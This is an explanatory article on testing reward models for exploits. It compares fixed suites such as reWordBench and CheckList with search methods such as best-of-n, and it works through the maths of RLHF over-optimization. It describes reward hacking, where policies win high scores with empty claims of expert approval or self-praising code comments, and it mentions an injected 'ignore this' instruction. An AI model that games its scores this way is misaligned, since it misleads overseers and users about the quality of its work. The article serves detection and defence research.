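# Testing reward models for exploits: fixed behavioral suites compared with optimization-based search

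## Reward models, exploits and the two ways of looking for them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training produces far more responses than people could grade, so the reward model grades them instead. The language model being trained, called the policy, shifts towards whatever scores well.

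A reward model's scores only approximate what people want. An exploit is a kind of response that scores highly even though people would judge it bad. If a policy produces such a response during training, the high score reinforces it. Developers want to find exploits before this happens, and they can do so with a fixed suite or a search. A fixed suite is a set of test inputs and expected behaviors that someone wrote in advance, without reference to the particular reward model. A search uses the reward model's own scores or gradients to look for responses that score higher than they should.

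### How a reward model steers training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human preferences, then optimize the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

The preference data consist of prompts $x$, each with a response $y_c$ that a rater chose and a response $y_r$ that the rater rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

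$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the loss $-\log P$, averaged over the dataset. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training makes a strong adjustment toward reversing them. Once the chosen response scores 4 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.02 and training adjusts the scores very little.

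The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A score of 12 is therefore high or low only in comparison with the scores of other responses. The loss is also computed only on the pairs in the dataset, so it doesn't directly determine the score of a kind of response that raters never compared with anything. Exploits can exist among such responses.

In the last step the policy $\pi$ trains on the scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-following model it started as:

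$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. The objective has an exact solution:

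$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At $\beta = 0.5$, a 3-point lead multiplies a response's odds by about 400. A response that the reference model almost never writes can therefore dominate if its score is high enough.

### Inconsistencies, errors and exploits

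The literature on reward-model testing reports several kinds of failure under similar names, and they differ a good deal in how much they matter.

An inconsistency is a change in score without a change in meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) define a robust reward model as one that gives similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, and they show a leading reward model reversing its preference between two responses after a few words changed. They mostly check whether the ranking of responses changes, rather than the scores, because few edits leave a response exactly as good as before. For example, wrapping an answer in quotation marks arguably makes its style worse, but wrapping both answers should not change which one is better.

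Plenty of inconsistencies do no damage. If rewording takes a good answer from 2.0 to 1.7 while its rival sits at 0.5, the right answer still wins. And a reward model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for instance by giving every flattering answer two points too many however the flattery is phrased. (The word has a second use. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, call a reward model consistent if it can match similar-looking prompts to their different answers, such as the primary colors in additive and in subtractive color models. Their 7-billion-parameter reward models picked the right response 54% of the time, against 83% for people. In the vocabulary used here, those failures are errors.)

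A reward model makes an error when it scores the worse of two responses higher. Ranking accuracy, the usual summary, is the share of labelled comparisons that the model gets right, and it counts every error alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is too coarse. Under policy-gradient training, the standard family of algorithms for this step, a response raises or lowers its own probability in proportion to how likely it already is and how far its score lies above or below the policy's current average. A bad response whose inflated score is still below average will therefore generally gain nothing. A response that the policy practically never writes has almost no influence, even in an idealized calculation that includes every possible response. Some errors help, because underrating a mediocre response can keep the policy from getting stuck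 on it.

These proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. The result about rare responses also provides little assurance about long training runs, because its rarity requirement becomes exponentially stricter as training goes on.

Experiments support this. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Accuracy predicted the quality of the optimized policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when they sampled several responses and kept the top-scoring one (best-of-n) and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason, although it did not measure this effect. Each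 wrong judgment moves the policy in a direction that depends on the pair being compared, and the pairs that matter come from the policy as it changes, not from a stored test set.

An exploit is an error in a reward model that optimization can reach and that increases the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one dimension.

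Ordinary noise in a reward model's score does not make true quality fall as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then raises expected quality by a fixed fraction of the rise in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises by one point for every two points of score. In the paper's experiments, however, quality eventually fell while the score kept rising, which is known as over-optimization, so some other kind of error must have been present.

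Whether a policy can reach an error in its reward depends on what the policy is able to do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. The reward wrongly ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but this conflict disappears if the robot is unable to do one or the other. The paper also proves that, when the available policies are unrestricted, every imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Knowing that a conflict exists is therefore of little use to a developer without knowing whether training will reach it.

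### An average against a maximum

A suite of $N$ tests produces an average of pass/fail results over inputs that somebody chose beforehand:

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r \text{ passes test } i\,\big]$$

A search looks for a maximum. Let $g(x,y)$ be the verdict of a gold judge, the stand-in for true quality, and let $\tau$ be the level below which a response counts as bad. The search tries to solve

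$$\max_{y}\; r(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x,y) \le \tau$$

and it has found an exploit if the result scores above the honest answers to the same prompt. Nobody can try every possible text, so in practice a search returns a lower bound. If it comes back with a terrible response that scores 12, then the flaw is real (assuming the judge is right). If it comes back with nothing, the flaw may still be there.

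The two numbers can conflict completely. In an invented example, a reward model's score follows quality almost exactly, on a scale where the best honest answer is worth 10. For a given kind of prompt, the reference model writes an adequate answer, worth 5, in 90% of cases and an excellent one, worth 10, in nearly all the rest. Once in 10,000 responses, it writes only a sentence claiming that three experts have verified the answer, and gives no answer. That response is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 12.

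A tester draws 1,000 pairs of responses from the reference model and checks that the better response in each pair still scores higher after rewording. The reward model passes on 990 pairs and fails on ten near-ties, so its suite score is 99%. The empty boast has an 82% chance of appearing in none of the 2,000 responses. If it appears once, the suite score falls to 98.9%.

The exact solution given earlier shows what training would do with this reward model at different strengths of the KL penalty.

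| Policy | Share of responses that are the exploit | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.7% | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 5% | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 96% | 11.9 | 0.4 |

The reward model works well when the penalty is strong, but a weak penalty ruins the policy while producing the highest average score in the table. The reward model misses the last 1% of its suite because of ten near-ties, which affect neither outcome. Another reward model could fail a fifth of its suite because of small fluctuations in score and still have no exploit.

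Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that fits this pattern. They require the score and the true reward to be correlated on a base policy's behavior, and they call it reward hacking when optimizing the score leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the example, the correlation on the reference model's responses is above 0.99. Only the last row counts as reward hacking under their definition, although the exploit already makes up one response in twenty in the row above. Their definition deliberately lets the score be wrong by any amount on responses the base policy rarely produces, and a suite of typical responses has the fewest tests of that kind.

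Wu and colleagues designed their transformations by hand, without training them against any reward model, and say they expect learned, targeted transformations to do more damage.

### Where the verdicts come from

Without the constraint, the search is ordinary optimization, $\max_y r(x,y)$, and the high-scoring response it returns may simply be a good one. The reward model's score cannot show whether the response is good, because the accuracy of that score is in question. Every search therefore needs a gold judge or a substitute for one.

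People are the obvious judges of response quality, but they are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then get the "true" quality of any response at almost no cost. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this setup, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Such experiments measure divergence from the gold model, so they cannot detect any blind spot that the gold model shares with the reward model under test.

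When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, a program can grade the responses. But Shang and colleagues point out that these programs usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer.

A search may need thousands of judgments, so some searches use a cheaper substitute and save the gold judge for the end. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacking policy to find responses that the target reward model scores above its usual level for the prompt and that a second reward model scores very low. Such disagreement is informative only when it is large. In a test with a known gold model, its correlation with true quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacking policy's. The search also tends to miss responses that both reward models overrate, because the attacker earns little for finding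 them. Human judges and two large language models determined the final count of successful attacks on publicly known reward models.

A fixed suite faces a form of the same difficulty, because nobody can say whether the correct reward for a particular poem is 3.1 or 4.2. Software engineers call this lack of an independent source of right answers the oracle problem. They get around it with metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the idea to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu and illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative must have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for them is faulty, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. For a reward model, the rule might be that adding spaces around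 the punctuation in both responses must not change which one wins. Once someone has written the rule, a computer can apply it to any number of inputs without anyone having to label them.

*Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement-learning policies, notes that meeting such rules is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a reward model that gave every response a zero would pass every test that requires the score to stay the same. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from pairs in which one response is known to be better and counting how often that response still scores higher after the change.

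The rules can also produce false violations, since a paraphrase may change the meaning it was supposed to preserve. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and checked 937 of the reported violations by hand. Only around 62% of those were real faults.

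## How a fixed test suite is built and what its score means

Metamorphic testing began as a way to build new tests from the inputs and outputs of tests that a program had already passed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) argued that passed tests are useful for this, though programmers tend to set them aside because only a failure points to a bug. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if the network has no one-way links, the shortest route back must have the same length. The tester can therefore swap the start and the end, run the program again, and conclude that the program is wrong if the two lengths differ.

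They picked this test to catch a particular bug. Route-finding programs often make mistakes when they update the distances to points they haven't visited yet, and a program with that bug will probably go wrong in a different way when it starts from the other end. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming that a program has one of the errors common in programs of its type, then designing a follow-up test that would expose it. A relation is therefore good at catching the errors its author suspected, but whether it catches others depends partly on luck.

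Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, the full account of the 560,000 tests that Terragni's group ran, write a relation as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the program, $x_1$ is the source input and $x_2$ is the follow-up input made from it. For instance, if $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$, a program that labels sentences should give both the same label. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same, but some require it to change, for example when $x_2$ adds a "not". They implemented 36 of the relations, and the language models they tested failed 18% of the tests on average. Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, but the relations found some that those tests had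 missed.

### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into CheckList, a routine for testing language models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities the model should have, such as understanding negation, and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. The other two types check metamorphic relations. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the complaint should not make it score as more positive.

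In these tests, Google's commercial sentiment analysis service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases where the testers switched place names, and it scored the text as noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases where they added a negative phrase. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's services all failed on at least 90% of sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much the routine helps testers. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Six who received a list of abilities to test averaged 5.5, and six who received both the list and tools for generating examples averaged 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the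 list. Deciding what to test is harder than generating examples, since a computer can produce thousands of them once that decision is made.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that the commercial services passed some simple fairness tests, which shows only that they weren't unfair enough to fail those tests. They also say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. An input that someone has optimized against a particular model is a problem of this type.

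### Building a suite for a reward model

To build a suite for a reward model, a tester chooses a relation, generates variants, checks that they keep the original meaning, scores them and combines the results into a single number.

How a score should change when a text is edited depends on what the score is supposed to measure. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) give the example of adding relevant detail to a summary, which should lower a concision score but raise a coverage score. A general-purpose test of wordiness therefore can't have one expected result for both. In their system, a language model reads a scorer's specification, code and sample inputs, then writes tests for that scorer. Across five scorers, for qualities such as fluency and toxicity, the system produced 108 suitable test recipes, while a tool with a fixed library produced seven. On faithfulness to a source text, its tests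 ranked 11 judge models in much the same order as human-labelled data did (a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.10 for the fixed library).

SANE is between a fixed suite and a search because it adapts its tests to the scorer but doesn't use the scores to look for failures. The scorers it tests also have a stated criterion, whereas a general reward model is supposed to measure what people prefer, which is much vaguer. People may well prefer a longer answer to one prompt and a shorter answer to another.

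Testers generate variants with templates, simple programs or language models. A template that puts quotation marks around a response changes nothing else, but few real responses are wrapped in quotation marks. A paraphrase from a language model reads naturally but may alter the content. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, warn that rewriting an answer can inadvertently change the attributes that make it good or bad.

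For the check on meaning, Ludwick and Hsiao ask three separate questions. Does the relation suit this scorer? Does the generated text really contain the intended change? Does the expected result hold for this particular text? A test is valid only if all three answers are yes, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{valid}) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z)$$

If each of three stages independently goes right 90% of the time, about 27% of the tests are invalid. This error rate can easily exceed the reward model's own failure rate, which is one reason manual checks find so many false alarms.

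The final steps are mechanical, but the choice of summary matters. Let $\delta$ be the transformation, $D$ the original pairs and $\delta(D)$ the transformed ones. The usual summary is the drop in ranking accuracy:

$$\text{drop} = \text{Acc}(D) - \text{Acc}\big(\delta(D)\big)$$

The drop in accuracy is a net figure. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly. After the change, it gets eight of those wrong but correctly ranks eight of the ten it had gotten wrong before. The drop is zero, although 16 rankings have changed without a good reason.

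### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench out of RewardBench, a popular benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They apply 28 transformations in three groups. Nine are controlled changes made with templates, such as adding a random web link. Ten are naturalistic changes, including paraphrasing, adding typos, and converting the text to speech and back. The remaining nine each target code, mathematics or safety. Most transformations apply to only some of the prompts. For three of the naturalistic changes, a program compares each variant with the original and generates a new one if the two differ too much.

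Wu and colleagues tested ten of the public reward models ranked highest on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which give each response a number, and three were generative models, which compare two responses and pick the better one. The conference version added GPT-4o. Accuracy fell for both types and at all sizes, but the pattern varied by model. The table gives ranking accuracy before and after the change for two of the classifiers. Random guessing would score 50%.

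| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Prompt in a letter-shift cipher | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Role-play "jailbreak" around a harmful request | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% |

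The mathematics result shows that a suite can uncover flaws in a benchmark as well as in a reward model. In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore score 100% on these items by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. It had relied on the format for some of its correct choices, though a model that used only the format would have fallen to zero. Skywork's loss was the largest of the ten, and the other results ranged from a loss of 19 points to a gain of one.

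The netting problem also appears in the results. The accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 71% to 83% when the testers added meaningless strings such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both responses. This is a serious inconsistency, but it counts as an improvement when measured by accuracy drop.

The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who picks a reward model from the leaderboard may therefore be picking the one that best fits the benchmark's quirks. In some cases the scores changed a great deal even though the ranking held, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

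### Training a reward model to pass

The same paper contains the best evidence that the failures a fixed suite finds are worth fixing. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on responses with human ratings $s$ and added a penalty for scoring a response $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary training. They mostly used $\alpha = 10$. The table compares the resulting model with an ordinarily trained one on the four parts of RewardBench.

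| Part | Original accuracy, standard → regularized | Transformed accuracy, standard → regularized | Drop, standard → regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 points |

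The drop shrank everywhere, and by almost half on Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between the responses. But a drop can shrink because the model does better on transformed inputs or because it does worse on the original ones, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the model improved. On Chat Hard, about 4 points of the 8-point reduction come from lower accuracy on the original inputs. On Safety, the regularized model has the smaller drop even though it is less accurate on both sets of inputs. Wu and colleagues attribute the Safety result to their training data, which included no explicit safety examples.

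The remaining gains extended to transformations the model never trained on. On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy under paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average drop under the other transformations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. One of those transformations puts the better response in front of the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the standard model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. The regularized model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with $\alpha = 20$ it fell from 80.2% to 72.0%. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced a general sensitivity to surface features.

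They then used both reward models for best-of-n selection, with 64 responses per prompt, and also fine-tuned the language model on responses selected this way. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred the outputs obtained with the regularized reward model in every comparison, in up to 59% of cases. One judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the training paraphrases, but a second judge from another developer gave similar results. Length doesn't explain the difference. When Wu and colleagues compared only outputs within three tokens of each other in length, the regularized model still won 52% to 58% of the time, depending on the setting.

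These experiments show that a reward model that does better on the suite can also guide a policy better, but not that it has fewer exploits. Choosing among 64 samples from an unmodified language model is fairly mild optimization, and a response that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would rarely be among them.

### Testing whether a loss is real

A drop of two percentage points in a reward model's accuracy under some change may be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical question and replaces accuracy with a finer measure, the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the better response. Suppose the better response scores 2.2 points higher than the other before a change and 0.85 points higher after it. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking does, but the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

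For each pair $i$ in the test set, Zang and colleagues subtract the probability after the change from the probability before it to get a difference $\Delta_i$. If the change does no systematic harm, each $\Delta_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as bad as the real one. If the probability falls for all ten pairs in a set of ten, only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns is as bad as the observed one, so the p-value is about 0.001. With enough pairs, even a trivial loss can produce a small p-value, so they also report an effect size, the average of the $\Delta_i$ divided by their standard deviation. They call a reward model unsuitable for a scenario only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance.

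They ran ten scenarios on each of 26 reward models. Five add noise to the prompt, such as typos or a random username, and five restyle the responses, for example with synonyms or by translating them. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 13 of these 260 tests would come out significant by chance even if no change did any harm. To limit this, they adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false alarms among the tests it flags. The standard procedure finds the largest $k$ such that at least $k$ of the $L$ p-values are no greater than $0.05\,k/L$. Their version relaxes the threshold for tests estimated from the data to be more likely to reflect a real effect.

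By their count, 21 of the 26 reward models failed on a set of chat prompts. Restyled responses did more harm than noisy prompts, and synonyms and translation did the most. Translation is a debatable test, however. If both answers are in the wrong language, a sensible judge might care less which is better, and a fall in confidence would then be correct. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking only which response scores higher.

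The two suites agree on some models and disagree on others. The Skywork model in the table of transformations above lost 16 points under paraphrasing and has a large, significant effect size (0.44) for synonyms. But Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was one of only four models with no significant loss on Reward Auditor's chat prompts, while in reWordBench it lost 15 points under paraphrasing and 19 when random letters were replaced. Wu and colleagues also used this model to illustrate how changing a few words can reverse a preference. The suites use different prompts, rewrites and measures, any of which could explain the conflict. A claim that a reward model is robust therefore means little unless the suite is named.

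Zang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's measured risk was related to the performance of policies trained with it. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies with each. They trained one policy normally and the other on noisy prompts, with instructions that led it to write restyled responses. GPT-4o then compared the two policies on 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, format and language. The policy trained on noisy prompts tended to do worse against the normally trained one when the reward model's measured risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

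This is good evidence that inconsistency harms training when the training data contain the same disturbances as the test. The correlation is probably higher than for a typical set of reward models, because the ten came from the two extremes. The experiment also can't detect most exploits. If an exploit ruins both policies equally, neither will beat the other, and the reward model will look safe.

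### What fixed suites catch and miss

A fixed suite takes little work to run because it needs no new human labels or training. Its results are also easy to interpret. After the format swap, a developer knows what the Skywork model was relying on and can add training examples that break the pattern. Anyone can repeat the test on another model and compare the results, provided the inputs have been published. Nobody had released reWordBench when Srivastava and colleagues wanted to test their reward model on it, so they rebuilt it with advice from its creators. Their model beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations, but the original benchmark has 28, and the rebuilt inputs may differ from the original ones.

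The most important limitation for finding exploits is that a test can miss a flaw when it changes both responses in the same way. Suppose a reward model adds three points to any response that claims expert approval. If a test adds this claim to both responses, both scores rise by three, the ranking stays the same and the reward model passes. To expose the flaw, the tester must add the claim only to the worse response.

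Two tests on Python code show how much it matters whether both programs get the same comment. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after every line of both the correct and the incorrect program, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy stayed at 93%. When they put "# bad" in the correct program and "# good" in the incorrect one, it fell to 22%, and InternLM2's accuracy fell from 96% to 56%. The comments don't affect what the programs do, so the reward models were raising scores for self-praise or lowering them for self-criticism. A policy in training could exploit this, because it can add a flattering comment to its own response without adding one to the alternatives.

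Only three of the 28 transformations deliberately change the two responses in different ways: the good and bad comments, the format swap, and one that adds the other response's program after the end of each program. A tester could write many more tests like these, but would have to guess which features the reward model scores too highly. With a search, the tester doesn't have to guess, which fits Wu and colleagues' expectation that tailored attacks would do more damage.

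Most of RewardBench's responses remain recognizable attempts to answer the prompt after light edits, so high accuracy on them is little evidence of how well a reward model will judge the stranger text that a policy may write under strong optimization.

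## Best-of-n selection as a search

Best-of-n selection is the simplest kind of search. The tester samples n responses to a prompt from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A gold judge then grades the winner's quality. The tester repeats this over many prompts with increasing n, and compares the winners' average score with their average quality. The average score can only rise with n. If quality falls at the same time, the winners at large n show what the reward model overvalues.

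One large pool of responses is enough for the whole curve. Sort K responses from the lowest score to the highest, and let $g_j$ be the gold judge's verdict on the response in position j. That response wins a random draw of n if the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 responses below it, so the winner's expected quality is

$$V_n = \sum_{j=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\, g_j$$

This requires judging nearly every response, which is practical only if the judge is a model or a program. Human judges can instead grade only the responses that scored higher than every earlier sample. The i-th sample does so with probability 1/i, so 10,000 samples produce about ten such responses on average.

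Selection also moves the output distribution away from the starting model, by an amount that depends only on n. Let u be a response's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so that u = 0.99 means it outscores 99% of what the starting model writes. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by $n u^{n-1}$, because the other samples must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence:

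$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the formula is in general an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers to a question, both equally likely, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples the tester draws.

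### How rare an exploit it can find

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is never larger than n, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times more likely than it was. If the starting model writes an exploit with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each sample has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of containing an exploit, the chance of finding at least one is 0.16% with 16 samples, about 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. A 95% chance requires roughly 3/p samples, or 30,000.

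The invented reward model from the first section has an exploit that is exactly this rare, the empty claim of expert approval. The claim is worth 0 but scores 12, and nothing outscores it, so best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the samples.

| n | Chance that the exploit wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
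| 100 | 1% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |

Quality peaks near n = 60, but a tester can find the exploit well before it shows up in the averages. With n = 16 on 1,000 prompts of this kind, the exploit has an 80% chance of winning at least once, while it lowers average quality by less than 0.02 points. It is therefore useful to read the winners with the lowest grades from the gold judge as well as track average quality.

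### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how quality rises and then falls. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on their gold model's labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, by best-of-n and separately by reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the change in gold score:

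$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so quality fell less under optimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

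Results for single prompts are much noisier than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a description of a tornado, with a higher reward-model score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would prefer the sponge answer, so the gold model itself seems to be wrong here.

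KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. It grows roughly with log n under best-of-n, while under reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence both to improve quality and to degrade it. A policy can drift in ways that neither reward model scores, which adds KL divergence without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against reward-model score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A best-of-n test that finds no exploits at 6 nats therefore doesn't rule them out at 6 nats of reinforcement learning.

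The right n also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched up to n = 8,192. The best gold score selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact law is uncertain. The paper's theory implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. An n large enough to reveal exploits in a reward model trained on little data may therefore be too small for one trained on more.

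### Why quality turns down

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's value. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated, which economists call the winner's curse. Best-of-n likewise tends to select a response that the reward model overrates. But overrating alone doesn't make quality fall, as the earlier case of normally distributed noise showed.

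What matters is the top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true quality of responses at rank u, which makes the winner's expected quality

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

At n = 64, best-of-n puts about half of its weight on the top 1% of responses. A flaw confined to the top fraction δ has little effect until n reaches about 1/δ. Quality can decline as n grows only if Q declines somewhere. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that it changes direction no more often than Q does, so stopping at the first decline is safe only if Q has a single peak.

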